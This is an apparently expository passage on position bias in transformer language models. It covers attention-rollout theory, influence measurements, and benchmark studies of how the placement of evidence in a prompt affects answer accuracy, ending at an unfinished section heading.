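Position encodings that favor nearby tokens work against this drift. With ALiBi's penalty of *m* points per position, attention within a layer falls exponentially with distance. Across *t* + 1 layers, the share of a token *x* positions back is, up to constant factors,

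$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes by which information can cover the distance, with one step or pause per layer. Each route pays the same total penalty, *mx*, because its steps always add up to *x* positions. More distant tokens have more routes, and this can outweigh the penalty. The share is largest at a distance of about

$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

If the penalty alone determined the scores, attention would reach back 1/(*e*<sup>m</sup> − 1) positions per layer on average, so each added layer would move the peak back by that amount. With ALiBi's steepest slope in an eight-head model, 1/2, attention reaches back 1.5 positions per layer, and the peak after 32 layers is about 48 tokens back. With the flattest slope, 1/256, the peak is about 7,900 tokens back. In a text shorter than that, the share rises all the way to the first token. A real layer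 combines heads with different slopes, so its behavior falls between these extremes.

The corresponding theorem for rotary encoding needs stronger assumptions. It covers only the slowest-rotating pair of coordinates, and it assumes that queries and keys are almost aligned before rotation and that the pair rotates by at most half a turn over the whole text. Attention then decays with distance, though much more slowly than with ALiBi, and extra layers again move the peak toward the start. In earlier work, Barbero and colleagues showed that rotary encoding need not cause any decay when queries and keys aren't aligned, so this theorem describes a special case.

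### The swap test

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* reports experiments on whether the drift affects a model's answers, using small networks trained on a retrieval task. Each input contained eight items, each followed by its label, and ended with a query item. The network had to give the label of the item in the same class as the query. In training, the matching item was equally likely to be at any position. The test items came from new classes, so the network had to use the input rather than memorized labels.

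The test places the same item at two positions, with a different label at each. The label at position *a* counts as correct in one set of sequences, and the label at position *b* does in the other, with everything else the same. Since the two items are identical, only their positions can make the network prefer one label. The gap in accuracy between the two sets measures this preference. The table shows the gap between the first and last positions in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning a preference for the first. The input vectors share a common component, as word vectors do.

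| Position encoding | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers | 2 layers, residual | 6 layers, residual | 10 layers, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| ALiBi-style penalty | −9.3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | −6.4 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Rotary | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 10.4 |

Adding layers increases the preference for the first position in every row. With the ALiBi-style penalty, the preference shifts from the last position in two-layer networks to the first in deeper ones. The trend persists with residual connections. However, these networks are tiny, with one attention head per layer and inputs of 17 vectors.

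Other runs used training data with a deliberate position bias. When the matching item was always last, two-layer networks with rotary or sine encoding learned to prefer the last position by about 56 points. A causal network without position encoding still preferred the first position by 20 points. The causal mask evidently doesn't work like a general position encoding, from which a network could learn any preference.

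A U-shaped accuracy curve appeared only when the training data favored both ends. The architecture biased these networks toward the start, but the data caused the lower accuracy in the middle. Writers may also put important information at the beginning and end of ordinary text, and a language model trained on that text could learn the same pattern.

### Position bias before training

Pretrained language models don't show the collapse that the theorems predict, and the paper left this as an open problem. Two replies in 2026 point to residual connections as the explanation but support it in different ways. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derives each position's influence in an untrained network.

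Before training, queries and keys are random and unrelated, so attention is close to equal and the four-token calculation applies. Rotary encoding makes no difference at this stage, because rotating a vector whose direction is random leaves it just as random. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the text, with 1 for the end, and let λ be the same in all *H* layers. For long texts, the influence density is

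$$\rho(x) = (1-\lambda)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}(1-\lambda)^{H-r}\lambda^{r}\,\frac{\bigl(\ln\frac1x\bigr)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

A density of 1 means that influence is spread evenly over the text. *r* is the number of layers in which the signal moves through attention. The first term represents the signal that takes the residual path in every layer, so it applies only to the last token.

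Without residual connections, only the term with *r* = *H* remains. For two layers, that term is ln(1/*x*), which gives the first tenth of the text 33 percent of the influence and the last tenth 0.5 percent.

Chowdhury compared the formula with an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. For each position, Chowdhury measured the norm of the Jacobian, which shows how much the last hidden state changes when the input vector changes slightly. The predicted and measured rankings of positions had a correlation of 0.99. Removing rotary encoding barely changed the ranking (the correlation was again 0.99), and untrained GPT-2 models had influence profiles with the same general shape. This is strong evidence that a U-shaped influence profile doesn't require training.

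The formula supports a weaker conclusion about the middle than Chowdhury draws. The paper describes the middle as a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks with the factorial of the depth, but that estimate comes from the version without residual connections. With 24 layers and λ = 0.1, the full formula gives an influence density of 1.77 a tenth of the way into the text, 0.46 at the midpoint and 0.21 just before the end. Influence falls steadily and then jumps at the last token, which holds 8 percent of the total. The tokens just before the last one have the least influence, as in the two-layer residual example, where token 3 has the smallest share.

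The jump at the end also requires a small λ. At λ = 0.5, only about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the last token's signal would remain after 24 layers.

Chowdhury then measured the pretrained version of the same model on 200 texts from a question-answering dataset. The U shape remained, but its right side was broader, covering the last 10 to 15 percent of the tokens. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence grew from about 100 to about 1,000. When the inputs consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, sharp spikes appeared at the boundaries between excerpts. The untrained model didn't have these spikes, so the model must have learned them.

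Chowdhury interprets the persistent U as a baseline that normal training fails to overcome. The measurements fit that reading, but training may also have done little to reward a flatter profile. Recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next word, so a model could learn to favor them even if its architecture favored no position.

### Measuring the residual share in trained models

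Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, instead measured how strongly attention changes the hidden states in each layer of trained models. Earlier versions of rollout either ignored the residual path or, following Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema's 2020 method, gave it half of the weight everywhere. The new version computes the attention share of layer *t* from the lengths of the hidden states before and after attention, *X*<sup>(t−1)</sup> and *X*<sup>(t)</sup>, and of the update *U* that attention adds:

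$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert + \lVert U\rVert - \lVert X^{(t-1)}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert}$$

If the old state has length 10 and attention adds an update of length 2 at a right angle to it, the new state has length 10.2 and λ is 0.11. Such a layer preserves most of each token's state, so assigning half of the weight to attention would greatly overstate the mixing.

The team proves that the causal mask moves the rollout's weight toward the start of the text with each added layer, while a stronger residual path and a position encoding that favors nearby tokens both move it toward the end. The proofs assume that later tokens direct their attention at least as far toward the end of the text as earlier tokens do. On average over many texts, the models came very close to satisfying this condition.

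For models with ALiBi, the team set all content-dependent scores to zero, leaving only the causal mask and the distance penalty in the attention matrices, so the resulting rollout can't contain a learned sink. For models with rotary encoding, removing the content would also remove the position signal, so the team averaged the real attention contributions over many texts, taking value vectors into account.

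They compared the predictions with influence measured by gradients, which is how much the probability of the predicted next token changes when each input vector changes slightly. For each model, the main test averaged over 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens each. The table gives the distance between the predicted and measured profiles for some of the models. A distance of 0.1 means the predicted influence would have to move by a tenth of the text's length, on average, to match the measurement.

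| Model | Position encoding | Layers | Attention only | Half residual | Measured residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | ALiBi | 36 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| MPT-7B | ALiBi | 32 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| MPT-30B | ALiBi | 48 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM-176B | ALiBi | 70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | rotary | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | rotary | 36 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

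Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the mean distance was 0.62 for attention-only rollout, 0.60 with half residual, and 0.09 with the measured shares. The measured shares gave the smallest distance in every combination.

Attention-only rollout places practically all influence on the first token, so its distance from the measured profile is the average position of the measured influence. The mean distance is 0.62, which puts this average 62 percent of the way through the text. By this measure, the models lean slightly toward later context overall, although their first tokens have more influence than those in the middle.

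Collapsed profiles are a weak baseline, however. An even profile has an average position of 0.5, so it would differ from the measured profiles by at least 0.12 on average, and perhaps not much more. For MPT-7B, it might have matched the measurement as well as the new rollout did. The excellent fits for Falcon and MPT-30B are more convincing, because those predictions used no content.

An intervention also supports the theory. Herasimchyk and colleagues strengthened or weakened the attention updates in six models, then remeasured the influence of the earliest and latest tokens. The rollout predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons. This is better evidence of a cause than similar curves are, because the predicted shift followed a deliberate change to the models.

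### When residual connections prevent collapse

A residual path alone doesn't rule out collapse, as the eight-layer example with λ = 0.5 shows. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that whether an infinitely deep network collapses depends on the sum of the attention shares over all layers. If the sum is infinite, the first token's share approaches one, whereas if it is finite, every later token keeps some of its own signal. The theorem assumes bounds on the weight matrices like those in the original collapse theorem, and also requires any position penalties to stay within a fixed range.

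If λ is 1/4 in the first layer, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, these shares have a finite sum, and a token keeps at least half of its own signal no matter how many layers follow. If λ is instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit and the rollout collapses. The rollout also eventually collapses for any constant λ above zero.

Real models have a finite number of layers, so their shares always have a finite sum. The theorem therefore can't classify them as one kind or the other, and the size of the sum is more informative. For a simplified rollout that uses the same attention matrix in every layer, the team derives a condition that guarantees the first and last tokens each have more influence than the average token between them. For a 256-token text whose last token gives 30 percent of its attention to the first token and almost none to itself, the condition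 requires a sum below about 5.9. A model with 36 layers and λ = 0.1 meets it, with a sum of 3.6. If λ is 0.5, the sum is 18 and the guarantee no longer applies.

These forces therefore often produce a U shape, but they don't have to. Huan and Yuan (2026) reach the same conclusion in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, using a model that treats depth as continuous. In their model, causal masking can amplify sensitivity to early positions and residual paths can preserve a bias toward the end, but neither forces a U shape by itself. Their simulations are small, with 48 positions and four-dimensional vectors, according to Herasimchyk and colleagues.

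### Normalization and nearby tokens

Normalization can also bias attention toward recent tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Junu Kim and colleagues on LayerNorm, a common form of normalization. In a simplified model with very long vectors, LayerNorm makes second-layer attention scores favor recent tokens, even with residual connections.

A simple calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose the input vectors are unrelated and have length one, and the first layer replaces each by the average of all vectors up to that point. The dot product of the averages at position *i* and an earlier position *j* is then 1/*i*, whatever *j* is. Early averages overlap less with the current one, but they are longer because fewer vectors have canceled out, and the two effects balance exactly. Normalization removes the difference in length and leaves only the similarity in direction,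 which is

$$\sqrt{j/i}$$

The 100th token has a similarity of 0.1 to the first token, 0.5 to the 25th and 0.9 to the 81st. If a head's scores follow this similarity, the head will attend more to nearby tokens even without a position encoding.

Kim and colleagues' result is about how scores rank within one layer, while rollout estimates the influence accumulated over all layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't model normalization separately, yet their predictions are close for some ALiBi models, which suggests that total influence can sometimes be estimated well without doing so.

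### Late tokens in long inputs

If early tokens gain influence, other tokens must lose it, and those near the end lose the most. In a related problem called over-squashing, a fixed-size vector has to hold information from so many sources that some of it is lost. Lee traces the idea to recurrent networks, which compress all earlier input into one state, and to graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections of a graph. In a graph neural network, the number of sources can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

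Unlike over-mixing, over-squashing can affect one source token but not another, depending on how the tokens are connected. Lee describes the Jacobian, the sensitivity of a later hidden state to an input, as the most faithful measure of over-squashing. If changing the input hardly changes the state, the state has probably lost the input's information.

The connections in a causal transformer favor early tokens. With four tokens and three layers, information can reach the last token by 10 routes from the first token, 6 from the second, 3 from the third and 1 from the last token itself. The last token's disadvantage grows with the length of the text. In a text of 1,000 tokens with equal attention and no residual path, the last token's own input makes up a thousandth of its state after one layer and a millionth after two. The first token's share of that state after two layers is about 7,500 times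 larger than the last token's.

Federico Barbero and colleagues studied this loss in language models in their 2024 paper *Transformers Need Glasses!*. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* reports a similar pattern in the swap test, where the gap between the middle and last positions is much smaller than the gaps involving the first. This is expected if networks that concentrate on the beginning distinguish poorly between later positions.

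Residual connections largely protect the last token's influence, but not that of the tokens just before it. In Chowdhury's formula with 24 layers and λ = 0.1, the last of 1,000 tokens keeps 8 percent of the influence, while the one before it has about 0.02 percent. Trained models can make up for this with heads that attend to nearby tokens. The measured profiles lean toward the end, which suggests that models do this.

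### Recency from layer to layer

A measurement of individual layers seems to contradict the depth theorems. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) used short texts to estimate how much each input position matters to a prediction at each layer. The advantage of recent positions grew steadily with depth, while the slight advantage of the earliest positions faded. The pattern held when the team scrambled the words, so it doesn't depend on the meaning of the text. Function words such as "the" showed a stronger recency bias, and content words showed a stronger primacy bias.

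The contradiction probably comes from two different uses of "depth". The theorems compare networks with different numbers of layers, always tracing the output back to the original input. Rahimi and colleagues follow one network from its lower to its upper layers, where much of the information from early tokens has already moved into later hidden states.

The four-token example shows both effects in a model with two layers, where half of the signal takes the residual path. The table gives the importance of each position's hidden state to the last token's final state.

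| Point in the network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Between the layers | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| After the second layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Within this network, importance moves to the last position in higher layers, because the model makes its prediction there. Adding more layers would still increase the first token's share in the top row, so both findings can be true of the same model.

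### Influence and accuracy

Neither of the 2026 replies shows that lower influence makes a model miss facts in the middle of a text. Chowdhury explicitly does not claim that the Jacobian norm directly measures retrieval accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe "lost in the middle" as a matter of task performance and leave its connection to their influence profiles for future work.

A position's average influence, as measured by gradients, doesn't necessarily predict how much a model will use a particular fact at that position. A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in an input vector, and here it is averaged over many texts in which most tokens have little to do with the prediction. A question about a particular fact can make a few attention heads attend sharply to that fact, giving it far more influence than its position has on average.

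The swap test measures the network's answers, but only when two items match the query equally well. A network could consistently choose the earlier item and still find a single matching item at any position. Measuring that ability requires questions with one correct source whose position in the text varies.

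## How the position of evidence changes a model's answers

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) moved the evidence for each question through the input and counted correct answers. Most of the models they tested did best when the evidence was at the start or the end, and one model's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the evidence was in the middle. Later tests found that some models do best with evidence at only one end, and that in some very long inputs the start is the worst position. They also found that the accuracy of some recent models barely depends on position in short English inputs.

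### Three ways to move the evidence

The simplest test, often called "needle in a haystack", plants a fact at a chosen depth in filler text and asks the model for it at the end. The experimenter can vary the depth and length, and a program can check the answer. Liu and colleagues simplified the task further by giving models a list of paired random identifiers and asking for the partner of one of them. Success in such a test shows that a model can find and copy an exact match, but it is weaker evidence that the model can pick out the right passage among others on the same subject.

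Tests that reorder documents are closer to practical use, since many assistants answer from a handful of search results. The model gets a question and several documents, only one of which contains the answer. The experimenter changes only the order of the documents, so any consistent change in accuracy must come from position.

Researchers also reorder the options of multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer is always A in one run, always B in the next, and so on. Because A also comes first, this test can't separate a preference for the first option from a preference for the letter A. The options are only a few tokens apart, so the results show more about how a model chooses between answers than about whether it finds distant evidence.

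### The 2023 test with 20 documents

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They added 9, 19 or 29 distractor passages that didn't contain the answer. A search system picked these for how relevant they looked to the question, so matching words wasn't enough to find the right passage.

As baselines, the study also tested the model with no documents, so it had to answer from memory, and with only the document containing the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for 20 documents, or about 3,000 tokens.

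| Model | No documents | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

Even in 2023, only some models did much worse when the answer was in the middle of the context. With the answer in the tenth document, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no documents. The other three models did better with the documents than without them, wherever the answer was, and its position made little difference for Claude-1.3 and MPT.

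The U shape persisted across several variations. Random distractors raised every model's accuracy but didn't remove the drop in the middle. Shuffling the distractors, and telling the models about it, slightly lowered accuracy when the evidence was at the start and raised it elsewhere. Versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude with longer context windows had almost the same curves as the standard ones. GPT-4 was more accurate but also had a U-shaped curve. Among the Llama 2 models, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions showed the U, while the 7-billion version showed a bias only toward the end.

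One variation put the question both before and after the data. Under a causal mask, the tokens in a document can't attend to a question that comes later, so putting the question first as well lets the model use it while processing each document. This worked extremely well in the identifier test, where the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored as low as 45.6 percent on lists of 300 pairs and now made no mistakes. It made little difference in the document test. Models evidently fail to find exact matches and fail to recognize relevant passages for different reasons.

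Flan-UL2, a model whose encoder reads the input in both directions, had scores that varied by only 1.9 points across positions on inputs within its training length of 2,048 tokens. On longer inputs, its scores also formed a U shape. The small variation on shorter inputs fits the idea that the causal mask contributes to the effect, but Flan-UL2 differs from the other models in too many ways to confirm it, and the U shape on longer inputs suggests that training length also matters.

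### Measuring the bias and its uncertainty

Accuracy at the start minus accuracy at the end is the simplest summary. It is positive for primacy and negative for recency, but it can miss a U shape entirely. For Claude-1.3 it is −0.2 points, although accuracy at the tenth document was about 3 points below both ends. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, avoid this by comparing each end with the middle. With accuracies *a*<sub>F</sub>, *a*<sub>M</sub> and *a*<sub>L</sub> for the first, middle and last positions, they define

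$$\text{primacy} = a_F - a_M, \qquad \text{recency} = a_L - a_M$$

The lost-in-the-middle intensity is the sum of primacy and recency if both are positive, and zero otherwise. With the tenth document as the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo has a primacy of 22.0, a recency of 9.4 and an intensity of 31.4. The intensity is 6.4 for Claude-1.3 and zero for LongChat, because LongChat did slightly worse with the evidence at the end than in the middle.

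Whether such a difference is real depends on the number of questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's start-minus-end difference is *d* = 0.758 − 0.632 = 0.126. If the two accuracies came from separate samples of *n* questions each, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval would be

$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With *n* = 2,655, the square root is 0.0125 and the margin is 2.5 points, so the interval runs from 10.1 to 15.1 points. With 500 questions, the margin would be 5.7 points. With 100, it would be 12.6 points, as large as the difference.

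In fact the questions were the same at both positions, and hard questions tend to be hard wherever the answer is, so the true margin is probably smaller. If *f* is the share of questions that a model gets right at exactly one of the two positions, the square root becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{f-d^2}{n}}$$

If a fifth of the questions changed in this way, the margin for GPT-3.5-Turbo would be 1.6 points.

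Some studies report the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. This measure can reveal any pattern of position bias, but it is never negative, so noise alone makes it positive on average. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70 percent at each of five positions and the test has 500 questions. The average measured gap would be 4.8 points if results at different positions were independent, and 2.1 points if they had a correlation of 0.8.

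A flat accuracy curve doesn't always mean that a model uses evidence equally well at every position. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions scores about 50 percent wherever the evidence is placed, so a test can show an effect of position only when accuracy is well above chance. The curve can also be flat because the model answers from memory without using the documents. Some tests therefore ask about invented people, so that the model has to find the answers in the documents.

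Depth is also ambiguous, because it can mean the number of tokens from the start or a fraction of the prompt's length. The tenth document begins roughly 1,300 tokens into the prompt whether there are 10, 20 or 30 documents, but it is at the end of the 10-document prompt, halfway through the 20-document one and a third of the way through the 30-document one. The long-context GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 62.5, 54.1 and 50.5 percent in these three cases, so distance from the start can't predict accuracy by itself. A fraction alone doesn't show how far the document is from the question, because "halfway" can mean 1,500 tokens away or 50,000.

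### What happens as the input fills the context window

Veseli and colleagues measured input length as a share of each model's context window, the longest input it accepts. They tested six open models with windows of 8K, 32K or 128K tokens, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They placed the relevant text at the start, middle or end of unrelated filler and varied the total length from 6 to 100 percent of the window.

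Each of four datasets had 100 short stories, and each story had a retrieval question and a reasoning question. In one story, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question is about a stated fact, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian. All answers are yes or no, so random guessing would score about 50 percent.

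When the input filled up to about half of the context window, the models tended to do worst on evidence in the middle. This U-shaped pattern was strongest when the input filled around 38 percent of the window for retrieval and 25 percent for reasoning. When the input filled more than half, accuracy on evidence at the start fell steeply, to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy on evidence at the end held up. With a full window, Llama 3 70B reasoned best about text at the end, less well about text in the middle and worst about text at the start.

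The shift occurs at about half of a model's context window, which is about 4,000 tokens for an 8K window and 64,000 for a 128K window, so the number of tokens alone does not determine it. With 100 stories per dataset, the curve for any single model is noisy. The agreement across six models is stronger evidence than any one curve. A smaller test with Wikipedia pages and questions about obscure facts produced similar trends.

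*HELMET*, a 2024 benchmark, tested models with evidence at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128K tokens. The models generally did best when the evidence was near the end. Some, such as Llama 3, still favored the beginning to some degree, but in long inputs accuracy was often higher for evidence in the middle than at the start.

Veseli and colleagues suspect that the models saw mostly short sequences in training, or that short texts more often have important material at both ends. They didn't test either explanation. If either is right, models learn to make better use of evidence at the start only at lengths common in training.

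They also found that reasoning fails mostly where retrieval fails. Qwen2.5-32B answered 82 percent of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the matching retrieval question right, and 38 percent when it didn't. When retrieval succeeded, the position of the text mattered much less. Part of this link may come from the test design, because the two questions about a story have the same correct answer. A model that replies "no" whenever it misses the text will therefore get both right or both wrong. This could also explain why accuracy can fall well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

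### Models and languages that differ in direction

Two models of similar size can favor evidence in different positions when answering the same questions. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B lists of 5 to 15 texts, one of which contained the answer. They used 2,000 questions in each of five languages, and another language model judged the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for ordinary prompts.

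| Language | Qwen, start | Qwen, middle | Qwen, end | Llama, start | Llama, middle | Llama, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.2 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 93.0 |
| Russian | 93.4 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| German | 64.4 | 62.8 | 64.9 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 64.6 |
| Hindi | 61.9 | 60.9 | 64.3 | 72.9 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| Vietnamese | 71.3 | 70.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 65.6 |

Llama's accuracy falls in every language when the evidence moves from the start of the context to the end. In Hindi the difference is 8.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.9 by the formula for separate samples. Menschikov and colleagues conclude that Qwen favors late positions, but with ordinary prompts its largest start-to-end difference is 2.4 points, in Hindi, which is within the margin. The late preference is clearer in their averages, which include prompts that attached a relevance score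 to each text. These data clearly show that a model can lack a preference for early positions, but they are weaker evidence that Qwen prefers late ones.

In Llama, the effect of evidence position is about four times as large in Hindi and Vietnamese as in English. Language may not be the cause, because English accuracy was near its ceiling and the English questions came from a different dataset. German, Hindi and Vietnamese share a dataset, and their start-to-end differences are similar, at 7 to 9 points.

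Telling the models where to look didn't reliably help. When the right text had a relevance score of 1 and all the others had 0, Llama averaged 61.9 percent accuracy, compared with 68.7 percent without scores.

### Where to put examples

Prompts often include worked examples of a task, and their position can affect the answer even though they hold no evidence about the question. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, placing the same block of five examples in four positions: the start or end of the system prompt, and the start or end of the user's message (after the question).

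On the multiple-choice test MMLU, average accuracy was between 68.7 and 69.5 percent when the examples in the prompt were in one of the three positions before the question, and 45.2 percent when they came after it. Without examples, accuracy was 33.6 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. In pairwise tests, only the position after the question differed significantly from the others.

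Cobbina and Zhou found that on MMLU, examples work better before the question than after it. This doesn't establish the primacy bias they describe, because examples at the end also separate the question from the answer, which could itself hurt performance. The best position also varied with the model and the task. The smallest model did best with examples in the system prompt, whereas Llama 3 70B usually did best with them at the start of the user's message, closer to the question. Cobbina and Zhou therefore advise users to test placements instead of relying on a default format.

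Average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. When Cobbina and Zhou moved the examples given to a small Qwen model that sorted news stories by topic, up to 45.5 percent of its answers changed. Some changes turned wrong answers into right ones and others did the reverse, so the net effect on accuracy was smaller.

### Newer and larger models

Recent models show only a small drop in accuracy when the evidence is in the middle of the input, at least in short inputs, whereas the drop was larger in 2023. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test with 500 questions per language, placing the document with the answer at the same five positions. They also varied the position of the correct option in MMLU questions from A to D. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions, with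 the models' separate reasoning modes switched off. "Step by step" means the prompt asked the model to reason before answering.

| Model | Options, direct answer | Options, five examples | Options, step by step | Documents, English | Documents, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
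| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The gap on 20 English documents was 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and is 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues report that most of the 2026 models still do slightly better when the evidence is at either end than when it is in the middle. But with 500 questions, noise could produce gaps of about 2 to 3 points, so the larger models may have no measurable bias in English.

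The comparison with 2023 isn't exact because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset, which makes the right document easier to recognize than among Liu's carefully selected ones. In Liu's test, random distractors raised accuracy but didn't remove the U shape, so easier distractors probably don't explain the whole improvement.

The bias shrinks less regularly with model size than Li and colleagues suggest. In English, the document gap falls from 6.8 points for the smallest Qwen3 to under 3 for the 32-billion-parameter model, then stays level in larger models. In Arabic, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 has almost the same gap as Qwen3-1.7B. On multiple-choice questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning often reduces the bias more than choosing a larger model does. For Qwen3-235B, it lowers the gap from 12.1 to 2.7 points.

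The two DeepSeek models' accuracy in the document test varied less with position when they reasoned at length before answering. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which the reasoning mode did better. Without this reasoning, the model failed to resolve a conflict between documents in 25 of them and didn't cite the most relevant document in 18. The researchers found no clear cause for the other 22. Long reasoning may help because the model can restate a neglected document's content near the end of the context, where it is easier to use, but the experiment didn't test this.

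Twenty paragraphs fill only a small fraction of a modern context window, so these results can't rule out the loss of early evidence that Veseli and colleagues saw in nearly full windows. Gemma 4's score on the long MRCR test doesn't show whether the model loses early evidence, because the score combines results from all positions.

### Does attention explain the accuracy?

A strong attention sink doesn't ensure that a model answers accurately about evidence near it. Llama 3 models give their first token a very large share of attention, yet Llama 3 70B was least accurate about text at the start of a full context window. The amount of attention a head gives the sink is a poor predictor of how it divides the rest among passages with content.

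Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, measured how a model divides its attention among the documents in a prompt. They gave Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, prompts with 20 documents and averaged the attention that each document's tokens received, over all layers and heads, when the model was about to answer. The first and last documents received more attention than those in the middle, even when the documents were in random order. The prompt began with the question, so the usual attention sink on the first token wasn't included in any document's average.

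Relevance also mattered. The tenth document received clearly more attention when it contained the answer. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treated the attention to document *x* at position *k* as a sum:

$$\text{attention}(x,k) = \text{relevance}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \text{noise}$$

One way to remove position bias from a document's attention score is to put a meaningless dummy document at the same position and subtract the attention it receives. Suppose the first document gets 0.050 and a middle one gets 0.030, while the dummy gets 0.045 and 0.010 at those positions. The differences are 0.005 and 0.020, so the middle document is more relevant despite its lower raw attention.

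Subtracting the position bias from the model's attention works well for ranking documents. When the right document was in the middle of 20, it was among the three with the most raw attention in 21 percent of cases, barely above the 15 percent expected by chance. After the subtraction, it was among the top three in 68 percent. The raw attention did in effect reflect the document's relevance, but position had a larger influence.

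In the upper 16 of the model's 32 layers, they then redistributed attention among the documents according to the corrected scores. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this change for Vicuna and for Tulu-2-7B, another chat model. One set of questions is the Google set that Liu and colleagues used, and the other is about invented people. The last column gives the lost-in-the-middle intensity calculated from these figures.

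| Model and questions | Start | Middle | End | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Google | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 | 27.9 → 0 |
| Tulu, Google | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 | 32.9 → 32.5 |
| Vicuna, invented people | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 | 26.7 → 24.1 |
| Tulu, invented people | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 | 55.6 → 28.1 |

Accuracy for evidence in the middle rose by 8 to 15 points in all four cases. Because Hsieh and colleagues changed the model's attention but not the documents, this is good evidence that how a model divides its attention affects its answers. It doesn't establish that position bias in attention causes the whole U shape. In two of the four cases, accuracy at the ends also rose, so the gap between the middle and the ends stayed almost as large. The method also concentrates attention on the documents it scores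 as relevant, which would help even a model without position bias.

Hsieh and colleagues do not establish what causes the bias, and they note that it may be useful when important text comes first or last. Their method is also slow because it needs extra model runs to measure the dummy document at each position.

A remedy that takes less computation is to sort the documents by the attention they receive, so that the important ones end up where the model uses them best. With Tulu and the invented people, this gave 94 to 95 percent accuracy wherever the right document had started. On the Google questions, sorting also made accuracy nearly the same for every starting position, at 43 to 46 percent, but partly by lowering the best result. Accuracy rose 8 points when the right document was originally in the middle and fell 11 points when it was originally at the start.

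### Demands in the training task

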